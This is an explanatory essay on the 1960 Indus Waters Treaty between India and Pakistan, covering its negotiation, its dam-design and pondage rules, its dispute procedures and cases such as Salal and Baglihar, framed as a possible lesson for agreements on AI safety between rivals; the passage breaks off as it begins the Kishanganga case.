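# The Indus Waters Treaty and what it suggests for AI safety agreements between rivals

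## What dispute did the Indus Waters Treaty settle, and what did its authors hope for?

The Indus Waters Treaty divides the six main rivers of the Indus basin between India and Pakistan. Their leaders signed it in Karachi on 19 September 1960, after nine years of mediation by the World Bank. India has the water of the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej (the "Eastern Rivers"). Pakistan has the water of the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab (the "Western Rivers"), apart from limited uses that India keeps. The two countries kept applying the treaty through their wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999, but they never built a wider settlement on it. Since 23 April 2025 India has held the treaty "in abeyance", meaning that it claims it need not carry out the treaty for now. Rivals developing advanced AI may also face the prospect of a narrow technical agreement with an opponent they otherwise distrust, and the Indus treaty offers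 more than sixty years of evidence about what such an agreement is worth.

### One canal network, two countries

The plains of Punjab get little rain outside the summer monsoon, so their farmers depend on irrigation. The British built most of the region's irrigation system in the nineteenth century, and it is now the largest contiguous one in the world, according to *Troubled Waters* (Briscoe, 2010). Provinces and princely states quarrelled over their shares of the water, but a single government had authority over them all and could settle their disputes.

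Partition removed that government in August 1947. Cyril Radcliffe, the British lawyer who drew the new border through Punjab, had instructions to divide territory by religious community and had no power over rivers. Drawing on the World Bank's archive and earlier histories, Alam (1998) recounts in *Water rationality* that Radcliffe saw that the headworks (the gates that turn river water into a canal) needed joint control, but could only hope that the two countries would arrange it. They failed to do so. India, the upstream state, received the headworks at Madhopur on the Ravi and Ferozepur on the Sutlej, while canals that drew on them ran on into Pakistan. The Western Rivers reached Pakistan through Kashmir, a princely state that both countries claimed and were fighting over within months.

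At first, officials acted as though the water supply were not in doubt. In July 1947, a committee for the partition of Punjab agreed that every canal should keep receiving the water it had received before, so nobody put the question to the Arbitral Tribunal, which dealt only with the financial side of dividing assets. When the tribunal valued the canals on Pakistan's side in March 1948, it assumed that they would keep working and receiving water. Meanwhile, the chief engineers of East Punjab (in India) and West Punjab (in Pakistan) had signed a Standstill Agreement that preserved existing supplies until 31 March 1948. West Punjab let that date approach without securing a new agreement. Chaudhri Muhammad Ali, later Pakistan's prime minister, accused East Punjab of "Machiavellian duplicity" over what followed, but he also blamed his own side for "neglect of duty, complacency, and lack of common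 prudence".

On 1 April 1948 East Punjab shut off the Dipalpur canal and the Pakistani branches of the Upper Bari Doab canal, which supplied Lahore. The winter crop still needed water to ripen, and the summer crop needed it for sowing. Accounts of the scale differ. Niranjan Gulhati, who later led India's negotiators, wrote only that some channels near Lahore ran dry. In 1952 Pakistan's government said the closure covered every irrigation canal that crossed the border, and it relies on that description in *The Travaux Préparatoires and Circumstances of Conclusion of the Indus Waters Treaty*, an appendix to its pleadings in a recent arbitration against India. The water withheld was a small share of the whole basin's flow, but it irrigated some of Pakistan's most productive land, and the closure showed Pakistanis what India could do.

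East Punjab seems to have acted without formal approval from Delhi, and Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, is thought to have rebuked it afterwards. East Punjab said that if it let the water run with no agreement in force, West Punjab might acquire a permanent legal right to it. It also had an older grievance, that the British had built most of the canals in the west. By Gulhati's figures, East Punjab had 21 million people to West Punjab's 25 million, but less than a fifth of the basin's irrigated land.

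The water came back after about five weeks, under the Inter-Dominion Accord of 4 May 1948. East Punjab agreed to restore supplies and then reduce them gradually, giving West Punjab time to find water elsewhere. West Punjab agreed to pay for carrying the water and for a share of the upkeep. Any part of the charge it disputed would go into escrow, in an amount set by India's prime minister. The accord did not settle who had rights to the water, and the two governments were soon arguing about the accord too. Pakistan maintained that its finance minister had been made to sign without changing a comma. Nehru replied in 1950 that he could not imagine how any question of compulsion had arisen. Pakistan wanted to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, and India refused.

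The accord introduced the idea that Pakistan would replace the water it had drawn from the east with water from somewhere else, and that idea outlasted the accord. In 1948 nobody had worked out where the new water would come from or who would pay for it.

### Lilienthal's hope and Black's rule

David Lilienthal toured India and Pakistan in 1951. He had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public agency that developed a river basin across seven US states, and had then chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. In "Another 'Korea' in the Making?", published in *Collier's* magazine that August, he wrote that without irrigation, 20 million acres of Pakistan would dry up in a week. He warned that "no army, with bombs and shellfire, could devastate a land as thoroughly" as India could by permanently closing the canals. He added that India had never threatened to do this and denied any intention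 of doing so.

He proposed that India first confirm Pakistan's existing use of water, to end Pakistani fears of a return to desert. In exchange, Pakistan would join India in developing and operating the whole basin as one engineering system, with new dams and canals that would yield more water for both.

By his own account, Lilienthal thought the Indian and Pakistani governments could not negotiate over Kashmir while tension ran so high. But if they worked together where both stood to gain, he thought, a sense of community might grow between them, and in time that might lead to a settlement of Kashmir too. Political scientists call this line of thought functionalism, the theory that states which cooperate on practical tasks will come to cooperate on political ones. It relies on spillover, in which cooperation in one field leads to cooperation in another. In Lilienthal's scheme, Indian and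 Pakistani engineers would run the same river system together for as long as it lasted.

How much Lilienthal cared about reconciliation is debatable. Mehsud (2020), in *Lilienthal's 'Another "Korea" in the making?'*, argues that he mainly wanted to contain Soviet influence in South Asia. *A business case*, a critical article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, notes that he dismissed a plebiscite in Kashmir as "counting noses" and presented the territory as a gateway for communism. The two motives are compatible, since an American worried about communism in 1951 had good reason to want India and Pakistan at peace. The US State Department, which informally approved the idea that year, had modest expectations. It wrote that "a step in the direction of Indo-Pakistan cooperation may be achieved" if the World Bank could interest both governments.

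Eugene Black, the Bank's president and a close friend of Lilienthal, took up the proposal. In September 1951 he offered both prime ministers the Bank's good offices, meaning the help of a go-between with no power to impose a result. Two months later he set out three principles for the talks:

- The basin held enough water to continue all existing uses and to meet the further needs of both countries.
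- The two countries should develop the basin cooperatively, as a unit.
- They should solve the problem "on a functional and not a political plane", without regard to past claims and independently of political issues.

In practice, the third principle meant that the negotiators would be engineers. Black believed that engineers everywhere shared a language and a standard of judgment, and that they could agree where politicians had failed.

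Black's rule served only part of Lilienthal's hope. It kept Kashmir out of the negotiations so that the engineers could work. Lilienthal expected their work to help with the Kashmir dispute later, but none of Black's three principles provided for that. Any such benefit would have to come from the experience of joint operation.

### The Bank gives up on joint management

Engineers from India, Pakistan and the Bank first met as a Working Party in May 1952. Both governments had promised not to reduce each other's existing supplies while the work continued. The group agreed on how much usable water the rivers carried and how much new storage could add. It also agreed that existing uses deserved protection and that any surplus should be shared equitably. But by early 1954 the work had stalled, and the Bank saw no prospect of further progress.

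In its memorandum of 5 February 1954, which Pakistan quotes at length in its pleadings, the Bank gave three reasons for the impasse. First, even after full development there would not be enough water for everything both countries wanted, which contradicted the first of Black's principles. Second, because two sovereign states were involved, nobody could plan and run the basin as a single authority would, and the prospects for an efficient joint administration were "not favorable". Third, and most serious in the Bank's view, each delegation had drawn up its own comprehensive plan, and the two plans rested on different ideas. Lack of data was not a cause, and the Bank doubted whether any comparable river system in another country had such complete flow records.

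India and Pakistan disagreed about what counted as "existing uses". Pakistan counted the water it had drawn before partition plus water that the authorities had sanctioned but never delivered, and it insisted that all of this water come from the same rivers. India counted only actual past withdrawals and held that the replacement water could come from any river. Under India's definition, Pakistan's canals could switch to the Western Rivers, leaving the eastern water for Indian fields. Black had hoped to set the political question aside, but each of these engineering definitions supported one government's claim.

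In 1954 the World Bank proposed that the two countries divide the rivers rather than keep trying to share them. Pakistan would get the entire flow of the Western Rivers, except for a small volume of the Jhelum already in use in Kashmir, and India would get the entire flow of the Eastern Rivers. During a transition, India would keep supplying the water Pakistan had historically withdrawn from the Eastern Rivers while Pakistan built link canals, which carry water from one river to another. Each country would build the works on its own territory, and India would pay for the replacement canals to the extent that it benefited from them.

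The Bank proposed a compromise on water use. Pakistan would keep the quantity it had historically withdrawn, but India won its point that the water need not come from the old sources. The Bank abandoned joint management because it thought joint commissions "are likely to be inefficient except in extremely favourable conditions", and it considered it an advantage that its plan needed none. It argued that if each country controlled the works that supplied it, each would have reason to use water well, and neither would constantly need the other's consent. The Bank acknowledged that some adjustments would make the scheme cheaper if the two sides could be relied on to cooperate. It recommended none for the time being, but left the parties free to add them during the transition if relations improved.

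With that, the parties dropped the arrangement that was supposed to produce spillover. Lilienthal had wanted Indians and Pakistanis to grow used to running a river together, and the new plan removed as many occasions for doing so as geography allowed. The Bank still expected some political benefit, saying that independent supplies "should reduce the chances of disputes and tension and contribute to improved relations". This is a more modest claim than functionalism makes, because it concerns only the removal of friction. Separate supplies would give the two countries one thing fewer to fight about, but would also take away a reason to meet. Lilienthal does not seem to have objected, and when shown a draft he called the proposal "an ingenious one".

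### Pakistan's objection and the quarrel over the bill

India accepted within seven weeks. Its letter of 25 March 1954 contained one reservation, for future local developments in Jammu and Kashmir that would consume "relatively insignificant" amounts of water. Pakistan asked what the phrase covered, and a vice-president of the Bank replied that it excluded major works such as dams and tunnels.

Pakistan did not reply until late July. It objected in principle that the plan would permanently cut off water that Pakistani farmers had long received from the east. It also did not believe that canals alone could bring enough water from the Western Rivers to replace it. Pakistan accepted the proposal as a basis for agreement on condition that the western flow proved sufficient and that India paid its share. If the flow fell short, the Bank was to seek reasonable adjustments.

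Pakistan was right about the arithmetic. The Spectator (1958) later judged the Bank's first plan "perhaps too theoretical", even though it gave Pakistan an estimated 80 per cent of the basin's total flow. The rivers run high in summer and low in winter, so canals alone could not supply enough water all year. A New York engineering firm, Tippetts-Abbett-McCarthy-Stratton, studied the question for the Bank and found surpluses in summer but consistent shortages in winter, too severe for the Bank to regard as "tolerable". The Bank therefore amended its plan in an aide-memoire of May 1956. Pakistan would need reservoirs on the Western Rivers to store summer water for winter use, as well as canals.

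Reservoirs cost far more than canals, so the amendment reopened the question of who should pay. In 1956 the Bank held that India's liability should be based on the cost of the whole replacement system, including storage, but India would not accept a bill that large. Further schemes followed in 1957 and 1958, including an Indian one and another built around a tunnel at Marhu to carry Chenab water to the Eastern Rivers, but none produced agreement. The Bank broke the deadlock by setting India's share at a fixed sum and asking friendly governments to cover most of the rest.

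Nehru and Mohammad Ayub Khan, Pakistan's president, signed the treaty on 19 September 1960, and William Iliff signed for the Bank. On the same day Pakistan, the Bank and six donor governments signed a second agreement to finance the works. That agreement, the *Indus Basin Development Fund Agreement* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1962), sets out the following commitments.

| Contributor | Commitment in 1960 |
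|---|---|
| India | £62.06 million, in ten equal yearly instalments |
| United States | $177 million in grants; a loan of up to $70 million; rupees worth $235 million as grants, loans or both |
| World Bank | A loan of up to $80 million |
| United Kingdom | £20.86 million in grants |
| West Germany | DM 126 million in grants |
| Canada | Can$22.1 million in grants |
| Australia | £A6.965 million in grants |
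| New Zealand | £NZ1 million in grants |
| Pakistan | £440,000, and rupees worth £9.85 million |

The preliminary estimate of direct costs was about $838 million. India's payment, then worth about $174 million, covered roughly a fifth of that, and the United States took on more than half. The estimate proved too low, and the donors provided more grants in 1964.

Historians disagree about how far the money explains the treaty. The University of Bristol's *Do not renegotiate India and Pakistan's Indus Waters Treaty*, a briefing that draws on documents from four countries, lists the funding package among the unusual conditions that made signature possible, alongside a rare political opening for compromise in both countries. Alam puts political will first, arguing that money to carry out a treaty is useful only once there is a treaty. Her evidence comes mainly from the Bank's files, since India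 refused her access to its archives and she did not visit Pakistan's, so it shows the two governments' motives as the Bank saw them. The fund agreement supports a middle position. The parties recorded in its preamble that the promise of this assistance had "influenced" Pakistan in concluding the treaty. Pakistan could hardly have given up the Eastern Rivers without the means to replace their water, and India had declined to pay for that alone.

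The treaty was unpopular in both countries. Pakistani critics accused their government of selling Pakistan's rivers, and Indian politicians accused theirs of appeasement. Nehru told parliament that India had purchased a settlement.

### What the money built

To carry out the division of the rivers, Pakistan built two large dams, Mangla on the Jhelum and Tarbela on the Indus. The 1960 plan called for a usable capacity of 4.75 million acre-feet (about 5.9 billion cubic metres) in the Jhelum reservoir and 4.2 million acre-feet (about 5.2 billion cubic metres) in the Indus reservoir, with 300,000 kilowatts of generating capacity at the Jhelum dam. Eight link canals, some new and some enlarged, were to carry water from the western rivers to land that had drawn on the Ravi and Sutlej. The largest had a planned capacity of 22,000 cubic feet per second. The plan also included three barrages, about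 2,500 wells and a system of drains for waterlogged land.

Some of this was ordinary development, as the donors said, but the core of the programme was a replacement supply for fields that relied on water from India. Until it was ready, India had to keep delivering water from the Eastern Rivers. The treaty set 31 March 1970 as the end of this transition, with a possible extension of up to three years, after which Pakistan would have no claim to releases from those rivers. The separation could not be as complete on the Western Rivers, because India remained upstream and wanted to generate electricity from them. The negotiators spent much of the summer of 1959 on what India could build there.

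## How does the treaty divide the rivers and police the division?

The treaty gives each country whole rivers, so the two do not have to measure out shares of a common supply each season. India's Eastern Rivers carry about 33 million acre-feet in an average year (41 billion cubic metres), and Pakistan's Western Rivers carry about 135 million acre-feet (167 billion cubic metres).

India has "unrestricted use" of the Eastern Rivers, and Pakistan may take only small amounts of their water, for domestic needs and for some fields along tributaries of the Ravi. The rules for the Western Rivers are much longer, because India is upstream on them too. Article III obliges India to "let flow" all of their water, and then lists what India may do with it on the way. Technical annexures set the terms for these uses. Every disagreement the two countries have taken to outside judgment has been about the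 rules for India's hydroelectric plants.

### What India may do on the Western Rivers

India may take water for domestic use, which covers drinking, household, municipal and industrial needs. It may also use the rivers in ways that return the water, such as navigation and fish farming. The treaty sets no fixed volume for either.

Irrigation consumes water, so the treaty caps it by area. An official note from India's Ministry of Water Resources gives the figures. India may irrigate 701,000 acres beyond the area it already irrigated on 1 April 1960, but only 270,000 of those acres until it has built reservoirs and releases 0.5 million acre-feet from them every year. In 2011–12 India irrigated a total of 784,955 acres, against an interim ceiling of 912,477.

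The treaty also caps India's reservoirs on the Western Rivers at 3.6 million acre-feet in total (about 4.4 billion cubic metres), less than 3 per cent of the rivers' annual flow. It allots 1.25 million acre-feet to general purposes, 1.6 million to power and 0.75 million to flood control, and divides the storage by river. The ministry recorded that India had built none of this storage.

Both governments can check acres and acre-feet fairly easily, but run-of-river plants are harder to police. These hydroelectric plants use the river's flow and store only a little water, called pondage, behind the dam. The treaty does not limit how many India may build or their total power output, so Pakistan's protection depends on the design of each plant. According to SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty*, an Indian legal commentary, Pakistan has told arbitrators that India has 44 plants under construction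 on the Western Rivers and another 105 in planning.

### Limits on what a dam can do

A run-of-river plant consumes almost no water, but Pakistan worries about when the water arrives. An upstream state with enough usable storage could hold a river back while farmers downstream were sowing, or release stored water during a flood. Pakistan's negotiators wanted dams that India could not use to repeat the canal closure of April 1948.

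The water behind such a dam lies in two layers. The plant fills and empties the upper layer, the operating pool, as it generates power. It leaves the lower layer, the dead storage, where it is. Most of the design limits keep the dead storage out of the operator's reach:

- Outlets below the top of the dead storage would let India drain the reservoir and then withhold the river while refilling it. The treaty forbids them unless the plant needs one to clear sediment or for some other technical purpose. India must then make the outlet as small, and place it as high, as sound and economical design allows.
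- Spillways let floodwater past the dam. Water runs over an ungated spillway as soon as it reaches the crest, whatever the operator wants. Gates allow the operator to hold that water and choose when to release it. India may therefore install gates only where the site requires them, with their lower edge as high as possible.
- Intakes carry water to the turbines. A low intake would let the plant draw the reservoir far down, turning dead storage into usable storage, so intakes too must sit as high as accepted practice allows.
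- Freeboard is the part of the dam wall above the full water level. Spare height would make it possible to raise the pool, so India may have only what it needs to stop floods from overtopping the dam.

The cap on pondage limits the size of the operating pool, and operating rules restrict how the plant may use it from day to day. Over any seven days, a plant must deliver downstream all the water it receives. In any 24 hours, it must normally deliver between 30 and 130 per cent of that day's inflow. The rules are stricter on the main stem of the Chenab. India must fill a new plant's dead storage for the first time during the high flows of summer, unless the two countries agree otherwise.

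These limits make it harder for India to manage silt. Himalayan rivers carry a lot of it, and engineers would often choose to flush it out through large outlets low in the dam. In August 2025 a Court of Arbitration, a tribunal set up under the treaty, ruled on how far India may follow such preferences. Pakistan had brought the case and India refused to take part. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which acts only as the tribunal's secretariat, summarized the ruling in *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2025). The Court of Arbitration treated "let flow" as the general rule and India's hydropower as an exception to be read strictly. India must start from a design with no low outlets and no gates. If it can show that no other method will deal with the sediment or the floods, it must list the reasonable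 options and take the one that gives it the least control over the water. The Court also held that the limits may not be read so strictly that India cannot generate power at all.

SCC Online's commentary objects that phrases such as "sound and economical design" are subjective, and that Pakistan can use them to contest every project India plans. This criticism of the wording is fair, since competent engineers can disagree about how high an intake can safely go. The commentary also argues that a treaty made in a spirit of goodwill should not assume that India would do its worst. This is less convincing, because the design limits would have no purpose if Pakistan could count on goodwill.

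In a November 2025 clarification, the Court added that India cannot satisfy the design limits by promising to operate a plant with restraint. A government can quickly drop such a promise, but adding a low outlet to a finished dam takes long and visible construction.

### How much water may a plant hold back?

The treaty defines pondage as storage of "only sufficient magnitude to meet fluctuations in the discharge of the turbines" caused by daily and weekly changes in demand for power. It caps pondage in three steps.

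Engineers first work out the minimum mean discharge, a measure of the river's flow at its lowest. They average the flow in each ten-day period of the calendar across all the years in their records, then pick the lowest average. The power the plant can generate from this flow is its "firm power". They then calculate how much water the plant would need to store to deliver its firm power at the hours when customers want it. The maximum pondage is twice that volume.

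Suppose that the minimum mean discharge is 100 cubic metres a second and that the plant runs for 8 hours a day, passing 300 cubic metres a second through its turbines. Over a day it uses exactly what the river brings. During the 16 idle hours it has to store the whole inflow:

100 × 16 × 3,600 = 5.76 million cubic metres

Doubling that gives a cap of 11.52 million cubic metres. At its low flow, the river would take 32 hours to fill the pool.

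The result depends heavily on the assumed running pattern. In every row of this table, the river is the same and the plant uses the same total amount of water each week.

| Assumed running pattern | Storage needed (million m³) | Cap (million m³) | Hours of low flow to fill the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All day at 100 m³/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two 4-hour blocks a day at 300 m³/s, 8 hours apart | 2.88 | 5.76 | 16 |
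| One 8-hour block a day at 300 m³/s | 5.76 | 11.52 | 32 |
| One 4-hour block a day at 600 m³/s | 7.20 | 14.40 | 40 |
| Longer blocks on weekdays and short ones at weekends, at 300 m³/s | 17.05 | 34.10 | 95 |

Splitting the 8 hours into a morning block and an evening block halves the cap, because the plant never has to store more than 8 hours of flow at a time. Doubling the size of the turbines raises the cap, because the plant can use its water faster and collect it for longer.

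The weekend pattern has the largest effect. The plant runs for 10 hours and 14 minutes each weekday and 2 hours and 24 minutes each weekend day, always finishing at the same time of day. It delivers 128 per cent of the day's inflow on weekdays and 30 per cent at weekends, which the ordinary operating rules allow. Yet the cap is almost three times as large as with one 8-hour block every day, and the pool could hold nearly four days of the river's low flow. A planner could therefore get a bigger reservoir by choosing which timetable to assume.

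Pakistan originally argued that the cap should depend only on the river's flow at the site, leaving the timetable out. India had long counted the plant's installed capacity (the most power its turbines can produce) and its anticipated load (the pattern of demand it expects to serve). In August 2025 the Court sided with India by four votes to one, but required the figures to rest on a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection. Pakistan accepted the ruling and asked what the phrase meant in practice, fearing that it would be "hortatory but with few teeth".

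The Court replied unanimously on 15 May 2026 in its *Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026). Because the treaty defines pondage as "only sufficient" storage to meet real fluctuations, the Court reasoned that India must derive the storage from the way the plant will actually run, rather than choose a volume and then imagine fluctuations that would justify it.

The award creates a presumption rather than prescribing a number of hours. According to the secretariat's press release, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026), the Court will presume that a projection complies if the plant supplies power at times of daily and weekly peak demand and spreads its output across the days of the week in line with actual demand on the power system. India may use another pattern only if it produces specific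 information and data that justify it.

For the plant in the example, the row that applies depends on the pattern of electricity demand. If demand peaks every morning and every evening, the two 4-hour blocks fit and the cap is 5.76 million cubic metres. If demand has one long peak, the 8-hour block fits and the cap is 11.52 million. The weekend pattern would qualify only if demand fell that steeply on Saturdays and Sundays, or if India could document another reason for it. India had argued in earlier proceedings that how it ran its plants was its own affair, and that Pakistan could not object to a running pattern that obeyed the release rules. The Court disagreed and held that obeying the release rules does not by itself make a projection compliant.

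The same test applies to installed capacity, though the Court expected it to matter less there. Engineers usually size turbines for high wet-season flows, so a plant may have good reason to install turbines that the river cannot keep running in winter. The low-flow figure and the release rules already limit how much large turbines can affect the cap. Pakistan also wanted India to report separate capacities for firm power and for the extra power available only in part of the year, but the Court held that the treaty requires a single combined figure.

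Pakistan did gain a ruling that the pondage calculation must allow for minimum flows. The ruling applies where India has to keep some water moving below a dam to prevent significant environmental harm in Pakistan or in territory Pakistan administers, unless separate works downstream even out the flow. If 10 of the 100 cubic metres a second in the example had to pass the dam at all times, a plant running one 8-hour block would store 5.18 million cubic metres and its cap would fall to 10.37 million.

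The award leaves open how much pondage India actually used at two of its existing plants. Pakistan submitted the plants' operating logbooks and argued that India used far less than it had designed for. The Court had no record of the actual inflow to either reservoir, and it found that Pakistan's method was not consistent throughout. It still said the data raised "considerable questions and concerns".

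The treaty makes the award binding on both countries, and neither can appeal. India did not take part in this phase either, and it rejected the tribunal's authority when the ruling came out, as Nukta's *Pakistan hails Hague tribunal ruling on Indus Waters Treaty* reported.

### Data, notice and inspection

Pakistan can object to a design only if it learns of it in time. The treaty makes the Permanent Indus Commission responsible for keeping both sides informed. The Commission consists of one commissioner from each country, ordinarily a senior engineer, and the two commissioners are their governments' regular channel for all treaty matters.

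Each month the two countries exchange daily records of river levels and flows, water entering and leaving reservoirs, and canal withdrawals, and they have three months to send each month's figures. The Commission must meet at least once a year, alternately in India and in Pakistan, and report to both governments annually. Every five years it makes a general tour of the rivers to inspect the works on them. Either commissioner can also ask for a prompt visit to a particular site, and the other has to arrange it.

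At least six months before India starts building a run-of-river plant, it must send Pakistan the river data, the calculations for the operating pool, the design details and the expected variations in the flow through the turbines. Pakistan then has three months to object that the design breaks the treaty's criteria. If Pakistan says nothing in that time, it is considered under the treaty to have no objection.

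A government can meet this timetable and still defeat its purpose by sending the drawings when contracts are ready and the design can no longer change. In its 2025 ruling, which the award of May 2026 restates, the Court called six months a minimum and expected notice "potentially much earlier", while India can still alter the plans. India must explain why its proposed pondage is within the cap and consider Pakistan's objections carefully. If the two countries still disagree, India has to prove that the design complies.

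SCC Online's commentary argues that this invites delay, because Pakistan bears none of the cost when an Indian project stands idle. The complaint has some merit, since the treaty sets a deadline for Pakistan to raise an objection but none for resolving it. The Court thought early consultation would spare India trouble because the commissioners could settle more questions before either side had money at stake, but that depends on Pakistan wanting to settle them.

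### From a question to a dispute

The treaty has a separate name for a disagreement at each stage, and the name determines who deals with it.

A dispute begins as a "question" about what the treaty means or whether either country has broken it. The Commission examines the question first and tries to resolve it by agreement. It has one member from each country, so either commissioner can prevent a settlement.

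If the commissioners fail to agree, the question becomes a "difference". Either commissioner can then ask for a Neutral Expert, a highly qualified engineer, if the matter is on the treaty's list of technical subjects. The list includes whether a run-of-river plant's design meets the criteria for outlets, spillways, intakes and pondage. The two governments choose the expert together. If they cannot do so within a month, and have not agreed on a third party to make the choice, the World Bank appoints the expert.

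A matter becomes a "dispute" if it is outside the list or if the Neutral Expert decides that it is one. It then passes from the engineers to the governments, which may negotiate and bring in mediators. The governments can agree to set up a Court of Arbitration, or either can demand one alone if it concludes that talks are unlikely to succeed or that the other side is dragging them out. Neither government can therefore block a ruling by refusing to discuss the matter.

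A full Court has seven members. Each government appoints two, and the other three, called umpires, are a chairman, an engineer and an international lawyer. If the governments cannot agree on the umpires, outside office-holders chosen by lot select them. These office-holders include the United Nations secretary-general, the president of the World Bank, the heads of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Imperial College London, and the most senior judges of the United States and England. A government cannot stop the Court from sitting by failing to appoint its members. India has appointed nobody in the current case, and the other five members are deciding it.

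The decisions of both bodies are final, but a Court's apply more broadly. The Court held in 2025 that a Neutral Expert's decision binds the two countries, and any later Court, only for the plant in question and only on matters within the expert's competence. A Court's award also governs how later experts and Courts interpret the treaty. The drafters tried to keep the two procedures apart by providing that the rules for disputes do not apply to a difference "while it is being dealt with by a Neutral Expert". They did not say what should happen if each country started a different procedure over the same dam, as India and Pakistan did in 2016.

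The World Bank helped negotiate the treaty but has little power under it. It signed only for certain listed purposes, and the Court has described its role as "essentially ministerial", meaning that it carries out set tasks without judging the merits. After the transition on the Eastern Rivers ended, its main task was to help fill the posts of Neutral Expert and umpire when the parties could not. The Bank does not interpret the treaty or guarantee that either country will keep it. Neither the Bank nor any other body can enforce a ruling, so compliance depends on the government that lost.

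## How well did the commission and outside arbitration settle disputes?

Since 1960, India has notified Pakistan of at least 86 hydroelectric works on the Western Rivers. Outside judges have examined only three of them: Baglihar, Kishanganga and Ratle. The two commissioners or their governments settled the other objections or left them unresolved. The count comes from the Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025), which also uses the Commission's minutes to trace its history.

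The Commission first met in March 1961 and met two to four times a year for the rest of the decade. Much of its work was routine, such as arranging visas and setting up wireless stations for flood warnings. Resolving questions could be very slow. In 1967 the commissioners gave up on five questions and passed them to their governments. Four of the five were about the article that sets out the Commission's procedure for examining questions. The governments signed a settlement in January 1976.

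### Salal and Tulbul

India designed Salal, a 690-megawatt plant on the Chenab, with six sluices at the base of the dam to flush out silt. In October 1974 Pakistan objected that the design broke the treaty's criteria, which Dawn reported were meant to protect Pakistani irrigation.

The commissioners were still exchanging versions of the question in 1976, so the two governments took over and reached an agreement on 14 April 1978. The Lok Sabha's *Agreement between India and Pakistan regarding design of Salal Hydro-Electric Plant* (1978) records that Atal Bihari Vajpayee, then India's foreign minister, announced the agreement to the lower house of parliament. India gave up most of its defences against silt. It permanently plugged the six sluices and agreed not to use six other gates meant to keep silt out, according to official documents cited by NDTV (2026).

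India kept this bargain for more than four decades, and the reservoir filled with silt. The Daily Excelsior's *Salal power station reservoir suffers dramatic loss of storage* puts the loss at up to 96 per cent. The news site News Arena India gives the remaining volume as 9.91 million cubic metres, down from 284 million. The effect on electricity generation is smaller than these figures imply, since India designed Salal without an operating pool and never meant to generate power from stored water. But silt that reaches the intakes can still damage turbines.

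Indian critics now treat Salal as a warning against concessions. *Engineering in Handcuffs under the Indus Waters Treaty*, from the Indian research centre NatStrat, complains that India plugged the sluices and lowered the dam although the treaty did not require it. Nobody tested that claim in 1978. If the dispute had gone to judgment under the test that the Court of Arbitration set for low outlets in 2025, India might have kept some of the sluices. Since suspending the treaty, India has been clearing silt from the reservoir and has invited bids to reopen the sluices.

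India and Pakistan never settled their dispute over the Tulbul project on the Jhelum. India wanted to build a 134-metre barrier with a navigation lock just below Wular Lake in Kashmir. It would have raised the winter depth of a 20-kilometre stretch of river from 0.8 to 1.2 metres, enough for boats. An Indian consultant set out both sides' arguments in Water Power Magazine (2007). Pakistan called the project a barrage, said the treaty barred India from storing water there, and feared it would harm a system of three canals downstream. India replied that the lake already existed, that the barrier would only regulate its outflow, and that a fuller river in winter would help both countries.

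Work on India's Tulbul project began in 1984 and stopped in 1987, after Pakistan objected. The commissioners discussed whether the treaty covered the project, but neither government asked for a Neutral Expert or a court. Pakistan got the result it wanted without a ruling on whether its objection was correct. The treaty let either side force a ruling, so India's choice to leave the works idle suggests it did not think Tulbul worth a legal fight.

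### Baglihar: an engineer decides

India notified Pakistan of the Baglihar plant, also on the Chenab, in May 1992, and Pakistan objected that August. Pakistan feared that India could use the dam's gates and storage to control the timing of the river's flow, harming Pakistan's farms and security. The Commission discussed the design at eight meetings between March 2000 and May 2004, and senior officials met twice more. By then India had arranged to build the plant. In January 2005 Pakistan asked the World Bank for a Neutral Expert, the first such request under the treaty.

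The Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss professor of civil engineering. He held five meetings with the parties, visited the site and inspected a hydraulic model of the dam before giving his decision on 12 February 2007. Most of the rival figures are in the Lok Sabha's *Baglihar Hydro Electric Project* (2007), a ministerial answer to Indian members of parliament, and the rest are in the Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007).

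| Point at issue | India's design | Pakistan's position | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum pondage | 37.5 million m³ | 6.22 million m³ | 32.56 million m³ |
| Freeboard | 4.5 m | 0.84 m | 3 m |
| Flood the dam must withstand | 16,500 m³/s | 14,900 m³/s | 16,500 m³/s |
| Turbine intakes | As designed | About 7 m higher | 3 m higher |
| Spillway gates | Gated, with five low outlets | No gates needed | India's design upheld |

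Lafitte's figure for pondage was less than a sixth of the way from India's to Pakistan's. He accepted India's premise that pondage exists to match output to customers' demand, and rejected Pakistan's method, which assumed a plant running at constant power. His figure was lower than India's only because he assumed a slightly different daily pattern of generation.

He also read the treaty's references to sound design and accepted practice as requiring modern engineering. To decide whether Baglihar needed gates, he looked at about 13,000 spillways around the world and found that 89 per cent of those built for floods above 14,000 cubic metres a second had gates. He approved the five low outlets and even suggested placing them eight metres lower to protect a nearby town from flooding.

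Lafitte then held that India should lower the reservoir every monsoon to about 17 metres below the top of the dead storage to clear silt. The treaty rules out using dead storage for operations, but Lafitte took operations to mean generating power, so he concluded that India could empty part of it for maintenance. His reading made engineering sense, but it gave India regular access to water that the design limits were supposed to prevent it from controlling.

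Both governments claimed victory. Pakistan's water minister said that three of Pakistan's four objections had been upheld. India replied that the three changes "all arise from calculations and not from basic principles", which is a fair description of the result. India accepted the decision, and the specification that Water Power Magazine printed afterwards includes the smaller pool and higher intakes. Pakistan reserved the right to raise the issue of the spillways again "at an appropriate forum".

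The dam caused another dispute when Pakistan said that India had broken the treaty by holding back the Chenab in September 2008 to fill the reservoir. Pakistan demanded compensation for 0.2 million acre-feet of lost water (about 247 million cubic metres), and talks continued through 2009. Outlook India's *Remember Radcliffe* recounts that in June 2010 India promised to take more care, and Pakistan accepted. The two governments could still settle a dispute by themselves, although Pakistan received no compensation.

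### Kishanganga: a court decides

The Kishanganga, which Pakistan calls the Neelum, is a tributary of the Jhelum that crosses from Indian-administered to Pakistani-administered Kashmir. India planned to send some of its water through a tunnel to a 330-megawatt power station and release it into another tributary of the Jhelum. The water would still reach Pakistan through the Jhelum, but it would bypass a long stretch of the Neelum, where Pakistan was planning the Neelum–Jhelum power plant.

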